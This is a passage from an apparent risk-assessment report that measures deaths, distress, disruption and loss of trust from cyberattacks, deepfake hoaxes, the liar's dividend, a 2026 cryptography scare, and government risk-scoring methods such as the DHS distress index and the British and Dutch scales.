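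Patients who go elsewhere can overload the hospitals that receive them. In May 2021 ransomware struck a hospital group in San Diego. Christian Dameff and his colleagues examined nearly 20,000 visits to two neighbouring emergency departments in the weeks before, during and after the attack. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 before the attack to 360 during it, and the number of confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. Strokes presumably rose because ambulances took patients to hospitals that were still working, and some of those patients would have spent longer on the road. The study didn't measure how many died as a result.

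Investigators can sometimes link a particular death to an outage, but it takes time. In the summer of 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, led the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, one of the hospitals confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the causes.

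Some attacks on hospitals have had no detectable death toll. When the WannaCry malware spread through the English health service in 2017, infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients, but Saira Ghafur and her colleagues found no increase in deaths. The attack was brief, and staff mostly postponed care that could wait. A small increase would also have been hard to detect statistically, as it is for most single outages. In the invented region from the first section, three million people lose the emergency telephone number for five days. At nine deaths per 1,000 people per year, about 370 of them would die in those five days anyway. Chance typically moves such a total by its square root, about 19, and a careful researcher would want to see a rise of roughly twice that before ruling chance out. An outage that killed 30 extra people could therefore go unnoticed in the totals.

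A low death toll reported soon after an outage is weak evidence that few people died, but it is not evidence of a large hidden toll either. Some excess deaths are of people who would have lived only a few weeks longer. Before using a casualty figure, an assessor should check whether it comes from death certificates or from comparing total deaths with the number expected. If it comes from certificates, the assessor should add a range for missed deaths.

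### Distress after attacks that kill nobody

Daphna Canetti, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, political scientists who have worked together at the University of Haifa, have tested whether a non-lethal attack can distress people who only hear about it. In their experiments, they and their colleagues show some volunteers a realistic television news report of a fictional cyberattack that kills people, and show others a report of one that only stops services or costs money. A control group sees neither report.

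In one experiment, Israeli volunteers felt more personally insecure after a simulated cyberattack, and their saliva contained more cortisol, a stress hormone. In *Cyberterrorism* (2017), Gross, Canetti and Vashdi found that lethal and non-lethal cyberattacks alike made people feel more threatened and less secure. Those who felt most threatened were also the most willing to accept government surveillance of the internet and military action against the attackers. The researchers later pooled eighteen of their own studies, with about 6,000 participants, and concluded that reports of cyberattacks and reports of conventional political violence cause comparable distress.

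Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed news reports to about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation. Anger, but not anxiety or a sense of threat, explained the link between seeing the report and wanting to retaliate.

Reports of non-lethal attacks also changed which domestic policies people supported. Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes toward Cybersecurity Policies*, assigned 1,022 Israelis to similar reports about national infrastructure. Reports of both lethal and non-lethal attacks increased support for stricter cybersecurity rules, and here the sense of threat did explain the effect. People who read about lethal attacks tended to want the government to warn citizens of attacks,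 while those who read about non-lethal ones leaned towards more official oversight. The two experiments are compatible if anger makes people want to punish an enemy abroad and a sense of threat makes them want protection at home.

A death toll therefore seems to be a fair guide to how strongly the public will demand retaliation but a poor guide to how upset people will be. The experiments can't show how long the distress lasts, because the researchers measured it soon after participants watched a short film. In London and New York, most symptoms faded within months even after real attacks that killed people, so distress over a report of a failed power station might fade within days. Many of the participants were Israelis, whose long experience of terrorism could make them either more alert to such reports or more used to them. Viewers of the film also learn immediately that someone has attacked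 their country, whereas people in a real outage may not know for days whether an attack caused it.

### What AI-assisted attacks had disrupted by late 2026

The best-confirmed AI-assisted attack to interrupt services was a modest one on the European Commission. In November 2026 the Commission acknowledged the attack, which it had detected on 22 October and which its spokesman called an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, 2026). The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, as Colonial had done with its pipeline. The disruption lasted around ten days, according to *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026). For part of that time officials couldn't see their salary information, request leave or claim back medical expenses. This inconvenienced staff but did not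 cut the public off from an essential service.

Attacks on water supplies affected more important services, but the evidence that AI helped is weaker. In April 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers linked to Iran had disrupted equipment at some drinking water and wastewater systems, but its warning did not mention AI (EPA, 2026). In July a coordinated intrusion disabled industrial controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). Some utilities told residents to boil their water and had staff run the equipment by hand, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). In some places, manual operation continued for a sustained period (WaterISAC, 2026, *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater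 Utilities to Protect OT*).

CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, counted more than 100 targeted water systems across at least 12 states in July alone, but said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). By November the FBI was describing attacks, some of them causing flooding or a loss of water pressure, in at least seven states, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026). The term "significant disruption" apparently excludes problems that could be serious for a small town.

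The official evidence of AI use dates from August, when five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated tools against a common type of industrial controller. The agencies described this activity as reconnaissance and developing capabilities, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also distinguishes it from confirmed destructive attacks. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) adds that the controller had played a key part in the continuing attacks on water systems. It is therefore plausible that AI contributed to some boil-water notices, but no agency has linked it to a specific notice.

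The same article covers a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, which The Telegraph blamed on Iran-backed hackers. The shutdown did not affect Britain's wider electricity supply. A security specialist had only medium confidence that the same hackers were behind the American water incidents, so AI's role in the shutdown is even more doubtful than in those incidents.

It is well established that hackers used commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, against the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026 (OECD, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, 2026). They got into its office computers, but Dragos, a security company that examined the attack, found no evidence that they had compromised the systems that run the water supply, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility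 OT systems*.

These cases suggest that AI was increasing the number of attempted attacks sooner than the harm from each successful one, as Kempkey and colleagues expected of terrorism. Experts told Axios that AI had reduced the time, cost and skill needed to exploit existing weaknesses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The paper also finds that most AI companies set their cyber thresholds by what a model can do.

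Small attacks can add up, though a threshold applied to each incident separately leaves them out. Suppose 100 attacks each leave 5,000 people without safe tap water for three days. The total is 1.5 million person-days, a tenth of the 15 million in the hypothetical attack on the emergency telephone number. By this measure, frequency alone doesn't make small attacks the main concern.

AI can also cause outages when defenders urgently repair software flaws found with it. In November 2026, failures hit American email, banking and air travel within a few days of one another. A halt to flights on 13 November lasted four and a half hours, the longest since the September 11 attacks (The Straits Times, *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there was no sign of a coordinated attack. He blamed an outage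 at the National Security Agency on urgent repairs to a software flaw discovered with AI, but officials attributed the flight halt to work to replace old copper wire, which had overloaded an ageing system (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

An assessment limited to misuse would exclude all of these failures, since nobody appears to have misused anything. Yet they caused fear, which is one of the effects an attacker might want. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had suggested on television that AI might be responsible for the flight halt. At a hearing on 18 November he said he was 98 per cent confident that no adversary was behind the outages, and acknowledged that they had caused "a tremendous amount of fear" online (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Some experts told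 ABC News that the cause was still hard to confirm without fuller evidence.

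## False alarms and the loss of trust

When American officials said in November 2026 that no enemy had caused the outages, they could reassure only people who believed them. If enough people stop believing accurate statements, the next emergency becomes harder to manage.

### Deception, scepticism and trust loss

A woman who believes a forged message that her tap water is poisoned might later make the opposite mistake, dismissing a genuine warning as another forgery and drinking the water. Loss of trust makes this second mistake more common.

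Healthy scepticism also involves doubt, but mainly about false claims. Suppose a town receives 100 genuine warnings and 100 forged ones. At first, residents believe 90 of the genuine warnings and 40 of the forgeries. If they learn to check the water company's website, they might believe 88 genuine warnings and 10 forgeries. If they become suspicious of every warning, they might believe 45 genuine warnings and 10 forgeries. They reject 90 forgeries either way, so a researcher who tested them only on forgeries couldn't tell healthy scepticism from a loss of trust.

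Efforts to teach scepticism can cause some false alarms and some loss of trust. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks and media literacy advice in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that they reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Fakes can also reduce trust among people they don't deceive. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake (a realistic fake video made with AI) of Barack Obama. It left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain had less trust in news on social media.

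### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets from the existence of convincing fakes. Someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a forgery, and people who know that forgeries exist may give him the benefit of the doubt. A test of how well an AI model persuades people of falsehoods would not detect this harm, because it can occur without anyone making a fake.

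*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an inference about how common fakes are. Suppose voters can't tell a real recording from a fake by watching it, and they think that a share *f* of recordings like this one are fake. Then:

chance that the recording is genuine = 1 − *f*

liar's dividend = *f*

When a politician denies a genuine recording, voters who think 5 per cent of such recordings are fake will give him a 5 per cent chance of being innocent, and voters who think 40 per cent are fake will give him a 40 per cent chance. His denial adds no information, since an innocent politician would deny it too. Because the chance depends on how many fakes voters believe there are and not on the true rate, frequent warnings about deepfakes could increase the liar's dividend even if few deepfakes circulate.

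Cameras can add a digital signature that shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it. This would stop people from benefiting by calling genuine signed recordings fake. But once most genuine recordings carry a signature, people have more reason to doubt those without one. This would hurt a bystander who films a police beating on an old phone that can't add a signature.

A false denial can help a defendant in court even if it doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time and money proving that the evidence is real. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of himself issuing an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice.

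### How well false denials work

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the main test of the idea, reports five survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched a video. In four experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

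Participants then rated how willing they were to support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him. Among participants who had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable to him. The same team found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

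False denials were much less effective against video. Three of the four comparisons showed no significant effect. In the fourth, from an experiment just after the 2022 elections, blaming opponents produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations.

It is less clear that AI has made lying more effective. In one experiment, a claim of fakery earned a politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the liar's dividend may therefore be no larger than it was in the past. Their experiments varied what the politician said, not how common participants thought fakes were, so they can't show whether AI has increased the dividend.

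The false claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. Only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no response trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose. The effect of a single false claim is also weak evidence of what hundreds might do.

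Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, challenge the finding that video is safe from false claims of fakery. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians were rated 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

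Much of that gap may be a penalty for confessing, since the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point difference came from participants thinking the video was manipulated. More worryingly, participants who had read one politician's apology still rated the video's authenticity almost exactly at "undecided", even though the video was genuine and the politician had admitted to it. However, slurred speech may look more like tampering than ordinary speech does.

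Political loyalty also affects which real videos people dismiss as fake. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that people often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

A case from Sudan shows that a false denial can fail badly. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though investigations found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of it and 1.9 per cent expressed trust. Many people argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and inside jokes, but that argument has become weaker as the technology has improved. The most-liked replies also may not represent the public.

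Mohamed also looked at replies to a recording of Sudan's army chief that really was fake. Of these, 82.1 per cent showed distrust, but most gave reasons other than AI, such as dislike of the person who posted it. People who reject fakes for political reasons will reject genuine evidence for the same reasons, so a high rate of rejection doesn't show healthy scepticism.

### Hoaxes that stopped trains and moved markets

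Fakes have also caused immediate disruption, though the recorded cases are small. For comparison, the table includes a false alarm that did not involve a fake.

| Event | Immediate effect | Time to correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of an explosion near the Pentagon, May 2023 | S&P 500 share index fell about 0.3% | about 20 minutes | market recovered the same morning |
| Image of a damaged bridge in Lancaster, December 2025 | 32 trains delayed | about an hour and a half | no published figure |
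| Video of a metro ceiling collapse in Shanghai, June 2026 | no reported delay | police notice two days later | no published figure |
| Mistaken announcements at German stations, October 2026 | passengers told to leave about 1,000 stations | soon afterwards | no published figure |

On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, showing black smoke beside a building, appeared on Facebook and spread to Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including that of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3 per cent soon after 10 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), and the dip lasted about ten minutes, according to The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*. PolitiFact found that local authorities denied the report within 20 minutes. Many observers suspected that AI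 had generated the picture, but its origin remained unclear.

A widely shared figure for the damage is much too high. WSB-TV (2023) quoted a financial newsletter's tweet that the image had caused a $500 billion swing. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so a 0.3 per cent fall comes to about $105 billion. Even that was a paper loss that lasted minutes, and buyers gained whatever sellers lost by selling too cheaply.

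An earlier hoax, which used neither a picture nor AI, moved the market more. In April 2013 the Associated Press's Twitter account, which had probably been hacked, posted a false message that an explosion at the White House had injured the president. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that American shares lost about 1 per cent, or $130 billion, in a couple of minutes and recovered about as quickly. Automated trading may have contributed, but the news agency's reputation probably made the hoax more believable than a realistic picture would have.

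After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake on the night of 3 December 2025, a picture that seemed to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, north-west England, spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway lines, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News (2025). Even if all 32 delayed trains had each carried 200 passengers and waited the whole time, the delay would have totalled 9,600 passenger-hours, or 400 person-days, compared with 15 million person-days for the hypothetical attack on emergency calls in the first section.

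The real figure was probably far lower. A commenter on an online forum, defrost, quoted a news report in which the railway expert Tony Miles said that most of the trains due at that hour carried freight or sleeping passengers and could make up time. Miles thought the larger burden was sending out a team to check the bridge, which could affect the team's other work for days.

Network Rail did not need to find the picture convincing to stop the trains. The transport minister Hendy (2025), in *Railways*, told Parliament that it had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public. Stopping makes sense whenever

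*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the damage is real, *L* the loss if a train crosses a broken bridge, and *C* the cost of stopping. With invented values of £50 million for *L* and £50,000 for *C*, managers should stop trains if the chance is above one in a thousand. As with the powder letters of 2001, a hoax can therefore cause disruption even when nearly everyone suspects it is a hoax.

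The Shanghai video also exaggerated a real event. A little plaster had fallen at a station on Line 18 on 12 June 2026. The next day, according to the police notice in 新浪网's *警方辟谣上海地铁顶部大面积坠落* (2026), a woman trying to attract viewers used AI to make a video of a large part of the ceiling collapsing. Police announced on 15 June that they had detained her. They said the video had a bad effect on society but gave no evidence of how large that effect was.

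On 16 October 2026, loudspeakers told passengers to leave railway stations in three German states, including Frankfurt's main station. n-tv's *Fehlalarm an Bahnhöfen in drei Bundesländern fordert zur Evakuierung auf* (2026) reported that the federal police and the railway company, Deutsche Bahn, at first disagreed about the cause. A day later, *В Германии на тысяче ж/д станций объявили тревогу* (Комолов, 2026) reported that police had traced the alarm to an employee who accidentally pressed an emergency button. That account involved neither AI nor an attacker. The mistake reached about 1,000 stations because it came through the railway's own loudspeakers, whereas the Lancaster picture affected one bridge.

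### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, an accurate announcement had a larger financial effect than any of these hoaxes. Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. On 2 December, American agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum standards, which are newer methods intended to withstand future quantum computers.

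The warnings were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that a notice issued by the National Security Agency alone described "a significant threat", while a statement from three agencies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Rumours had already spread that AI had broken RSA-2048, a common encryption standard. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, wrote that those claims appeared overblown.

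On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a partial explanation in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to them, the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods.

Bitcoin owners spend coins by signing with a secret key, so anyone who could work out that key from the matching public key could take the coins. 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), which cites the trade publication CoinDesk, reports that Bitcoin's price fell about 25 per cent in the week. It reached a low of about $41,400 and recovered to $44,600 after the joint statement. There was no public evidence that AI had broken Bitcoin's cryptography. With about 20 million coins in existence, a 25 per cent fall to $44,600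 is a paper loss of nearly $300 billion, about 300 times the usual monetary threshold for severe harm.

That figure is a poor measure of the harm the announcements did. Bitcoin was already falling, and according to Tangermann it lost more than 40 per cent between early September and 7 December. Some of the fall may also have been justified. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about two million bitcoins sit in wallets whose public keys are exposed. If those coins are less safe than investors thought, a lower price corrects a mistake, and the weakness would have existed without the announcements.

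Other losses were real and perhaps avoidable. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 24 hours exchanges forcibly closed $4.48 billion of positions held by traders who had borrowed to bet on digital currencies, so those traders could not wait for the price to recover. Prominent people added to the alarm with posts on social media. OpenAI researchers denied one of the claims, that the company had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum ones on the relevant mathematics.

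There is also evidence that the warning worked. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies backed the government's request. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own transitions forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The value of these promises depends on whether organisations replace vulnerable systems before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

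The announcements therefore seem to have been both a useful warning and a cause of harm. An assessor should attribute to them only the losses that a clearer warning would have prevented. Those losses are hard to estimate because some details that would have calmed investors, such as which algorithms were safe, might also have helped attackers find the vulnerable ones. The agencies could at least have agreed on how serious the threat was before publishing separate descriptions of it.

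As with the November outages, nobody misused a model. But false rumours contributed to the alarm, and someone could start such a rumour deliberately.

### Whether people stop listening

Tangermann reports that Axios warned of a growing "cry wolf problem" in the AI industry after the cryptography scare. People who have heard several alarms without seeing any harm may ignore the next one. Most of the evidence on this comes from weather warnings.

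The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared how deadly tornadoes were in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. About three in four tornado warnings were false alarms at the time. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than expected. This suggests that false alarms can lead to more deaths, although areas with many of them may differ in other ways.

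Surveys after hurricanes give a more reassuring result. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in South Carolina in 1996, after two hurricanes had threatened the state and then struck further north. Few residents said the earlier false alarm was an important reason for their decision to stay or leave. When a hurricane turns away, residents can see that it was a near miss and why officials warned them. Officials who warn of a secret flaw in cryptography have no such evidence to show the public.

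In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers decided whether to treat roads before possible frost. They trusted and followed advice slightly more when it had fewer false alarms, but giving them the probability of frost helped more. Officials may therefore do better to state their uncertainty than to stay silent until they are sure.

Hoaxes could also make a careful organisation stop responding, even if none of its staff grows tired or cynical. Suppose one in 200 alarming pictures of bridges shows real damage. At the invented costs used for Lancaster, managers should stop the trains for each picture. If hoaxers make such pictures ten times as common, only about one in 2,000 is genuine, and stopping the trains is no longer worth the cost. Trains would then cross the bridge that was damaged. Quick checks can prevent this. Hendy said that Network Rail verifies damage with cameras,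 drivers' reports and structural sensors, and a manager who can see a bridge on camera within two minutes can check every picture.

Whether trust recovers seems to depend partly on how people lost it. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had volunteers play a game in which they repeatedly chose whether to entrust money to a partner. After the partner behaved selfishly, a run of fair behaviour restored their trust. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology. On that evidence, Deutsche Bahn should find it easier to win back passengers after an honest mistake than a government would after a false reassurance. But the volunteers risked only small sums over a short session, and no comparable experiment has followed people through years of AI-made hoaxes.

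## Putting fear and disruption on a common scale

Governments compare floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks when they decide what to prepare for, and several have tried to score fear and disruption alongside deaths and financial losses. AI risk assessors could borrow from their methods and also learn from their failures, because a scale can include distress as a category and still measure little besides casualties.

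### The American distress index

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covered 23 kinds of event in the country's first national risk assessment, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011). DHS estimated six categories of harm separately: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. It did not add them up, because it thought no single measure could cover them all.

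DHS set different minimum levels of harm for different types of event. An armed assault counted if it killed or injured at least one person, while a cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion. DHS set no minimum for some events, such as terrorist attacks with chemical or radiological weapons, so that they could count for their psychological effect alone, even if they hurt nobody.

To estimate distress, DHS consulted academics who study disasters. According to *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), which documents the method, they set aside the fear that nearly everyone feels during a disaster, because they considered it normal and mostly harmless. They wanted to count people in "significant distress", whose reactions were bad enough to disrupt their daily lives, with or without a diagnosable illness. They proposed this formula:

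people in significant distress = *F* × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced)

A displaced person is someone who has to leave home for two days or more. The familiarity factor, *F*, runs from 1.0 for familiar events such as floods to 1.3 for unfamiliar or dreaded ones such as a biological attack. A result above one million meant high distress, one between 50,000 and one million meant moderate distress, and anything lower meant low distress.

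The weights follow research that found losing a loved one to be the worst experience in a disaster, followed by injury and then displacement. Suppose an earthquake, for which *F* is 1.1, kills 100 people, injures 1,000 and displaces 20,000:

1.1 × (500 + 1,000 + 10,000) = 12,650

The earthquake would therefore cause low distress on this scale. The experts expected four in five distressed people to recover, which would leave about 2,500 with lasting problems.

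### Distress without casualties

If an event doesn't kill, injure or displace anyone, the formula gives zero for any value of *F*. The false reservoir message from the first section would score zero even if it terrified the whole country. Dread affects the result only through *F*, so it can raise an estimate by at most 30 per cent.

The published distress estimates closely track the other categories. The best estimate for a hurricane is 260,000 distressed people, half of the 520,000 it would displace. For a wildfire, the figures are 55,000 and 110,000. The estimate for an influenza pandemic is 78 million, far more than for any other natural or accidental event, because about 77 million people catch influenza in the scenario and the formula counts all of them as significantly distressed.

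Violent attacks score very low. *Armed Assault* (2015), a draft from an update of the assessment, estimates that the average attack kills about two people, injures six and displaces nobody. With the experts' chosen factor of 1.1, the formula gives 17 distressed people. The draft's worst case is the 2004 school siege in Beslan, Russia, which killed 334 people and injured 810. For that attack, the formula gives about 2,700 distressed people, about a twentieth of the number needed for a "moderate" rating.

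Cyberattacks have no score. *Cyber Event affecting Data* (2015) explains that the team could not calculate distress because it could not find defensible estimates of deaths and injuries. The team did not assume a value of zero, since an attack on hospital records might hurt people without driving anyone from home. The missing score makes cyberattacks hard to compare with risks that have one. For attacks on physical infrastructure, the team estimated that 400 people would be displaced, based on the evacuation of an American military base after a power failure. That would add only 200 people to the index. The experts also gave cyberattacks a familiarity factor of 1.0, the same as floods.

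*Physical Attack on the Power Grid* (2015), another draft from the update, covers a scenario more like the outages described earlier. Its worst case is a blackout that lasts a day in a large city, kills 90 people, puts 400 in hospital and costs $5.7 billion. Even with the highest familiarity factor, the formula would give about 1,100 distressed people in a city of millions.

DHS's two decisions about distress also conflict. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Findings* (2015) sets no minimum death toll for events such as a dirty bomb, because they might distress the whole nation while killing few people or none. DHS kept the distress scores for dirty bombs classified but published its best estimate that 50,000 people would be displaced. If the bomb hurt nobody, the index would be 1.3 × 25,000 = 32,500, which is rated "low".

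Data from the attacks of 11 September provide a test of the formula. With about 3,000 deaths, 6,000 injuries and the factor of 1.2 that the experts gave to aircraft attacks, the formula gives about 25,000 distressed people. Including the assessment's best estimate of 50,000 displaced people in the formula raises the result to about 55,000. Galea and colleagues estimated that 91,000 adults in New York City alone had probable PTSD six months later. The index should be well above that number, because it is meant to include distress too mild to count as an illness.

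The experts had some reason to keep their estimates low. They pointed out that psychologists had greatly overestimated how many New Yorkers would suffer lasting distress after September 11. They also urged "extreme caution" in using their results, and acknowledged that nobody had tested the weights and that the index ignored both how long distress lasts and the effects of losing a job or savings. The formula is a reasonable rough guide to distress among the bereaved, the injured and the homeless, but it leaves out everyone else, including the audience that Jenkins thought terrorists wanted most.

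### RAND's scales for confidence and lost services

DHS later commissioned a method that separates fear from casualties. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) describes how a RAND team rated 28 threats and hazards on deaths, injuries, economic damage, environmental damage and disruption of government. The team added separate scales for loss of confidence in safety and loss of services such as electricity.

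The confidence scale draws on the research into dread described earlier. Analysts ask whether each of four statements applies to the worst plausible event:

- It is uncommon and poorly understood.
- It seems to strike indiscriminately, and people would have to take extreme measures to avoid it.
- People lack information about what is happening or how to stay safe.
- People could come to believe that the government can't respond effectively.

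The rating is "none" if none applies, "low" if one does, "medium" if two do, "medium to high" if three do and "high" if four do. Analysts can also answer "in some cases", which produces a range. An attack with no deaths can therefore get the highest rating, which was impossible under the 2011 formula.

The scale measures how frightening an event is, but not how many people it frightens. A poisoning scare in one village and a scare across a continent could both be rated "high". The scale also doesn't account for repetition, so a campaign of frequent small hoaxes would still be rated low. Willis and colleagues tried to rate the average effect on confidence over a year, but every threat came out "low", so they dropped that rating and kept only the one for the worst single episode.

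For lost services, the team combined the number of customers with the length of the interruption:

| Duration | Under 100,000 customers | 100,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a month | medium | high | high |
| A week to a month | low | medium | high |
| Under a week | low | low | medium |

The broad bands make the table easy to use but can rank two events in the wrong order. An outage that affects 900,000 customers for six days is rated "low", although it adds up to 5.4 million customer-days. An outage of only about 46,000 customer-days is rated "medium" if it affects 1.1 million customers for an hour. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such tables can give a smaller risk the higher rating. An assessor who has the numbers should use them and keep the bands for cases where only a rough guess is possible.

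### The British and Dutch scores

Britain and the Netherlands go further than DHS did by combining the categories into an overall score. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the latest edition of the public version of a classified assessment. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and estimate its likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they score each dimension of impact from 0 to 5, depending on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and then combine the scores.

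The overall score combines scores on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour and outrage, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. Fear and disruption can therefore raise the overall score even if no one dies. The government does not publish the formula.

The Dutch government has used a similar method since 2007. In the version it published in 2009, analysts rated each scenario on ten criteria, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), or zero for no effect. One criterion was disruption of daily life, which depended on how many people could not go to work or school, travel or shop, and for how long. For another, social and psychological impact, analysts considered whether the event would seem unfamiliar or uncertain, whether people would know how to protect themselves, and whether they would blame the authorities and lose trust in them.

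The two countries use these bands for deaths and cost, with the British figures taken from the 2023 edition:

| Level | British deaths | British cost | Dutch deaths | Dutch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | 1–8 | millions of pounds | under 10 | under €50 million |
| 2 or B | 9–40 | tens of millions | 10–100 | €50–500 million |
| 3 or C | 41–200 | hundreds of millions | 100–1,000 | €500 million–5 billion |
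| 4 or D | 201–1,000 | billions | 1,000–10,000 | €5–50 billion |
| 5 or E | over 1,000 | tens of billions | over 10,000 | over €50 billion |

The British bands for casualties are about twice as wide as those for deaths, so level 3 covers 81 to 400 casualties. Casualties can include people with psychological illness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyberattack on a water company that causes both physical and mental health casualties. The register rates this scenario "moderate", which is level 3.

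To combine their ratings, Dutch analysts gave each letter about three times the value of the one before it. If A is worth 1 point, B is worth 3, C 9, D 27 and E 81. The overall impact is a weighted average of these points. With equal weights, an E for psychological impact adds as much as an E for deaths, so a very frightening event can score as high as a deadly one. Some people will find that absurd, since an E for deaths means more than 10,000 deaths. Analysts can change the weights, and the Dutch repeated their calculations with several sets to see whether the ranking changed.

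### A price for a death, or a panel

Economists combine harms by converting them into money. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, which is more than the round $10 million used in the section on frightened people's behaviour. The department values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death.

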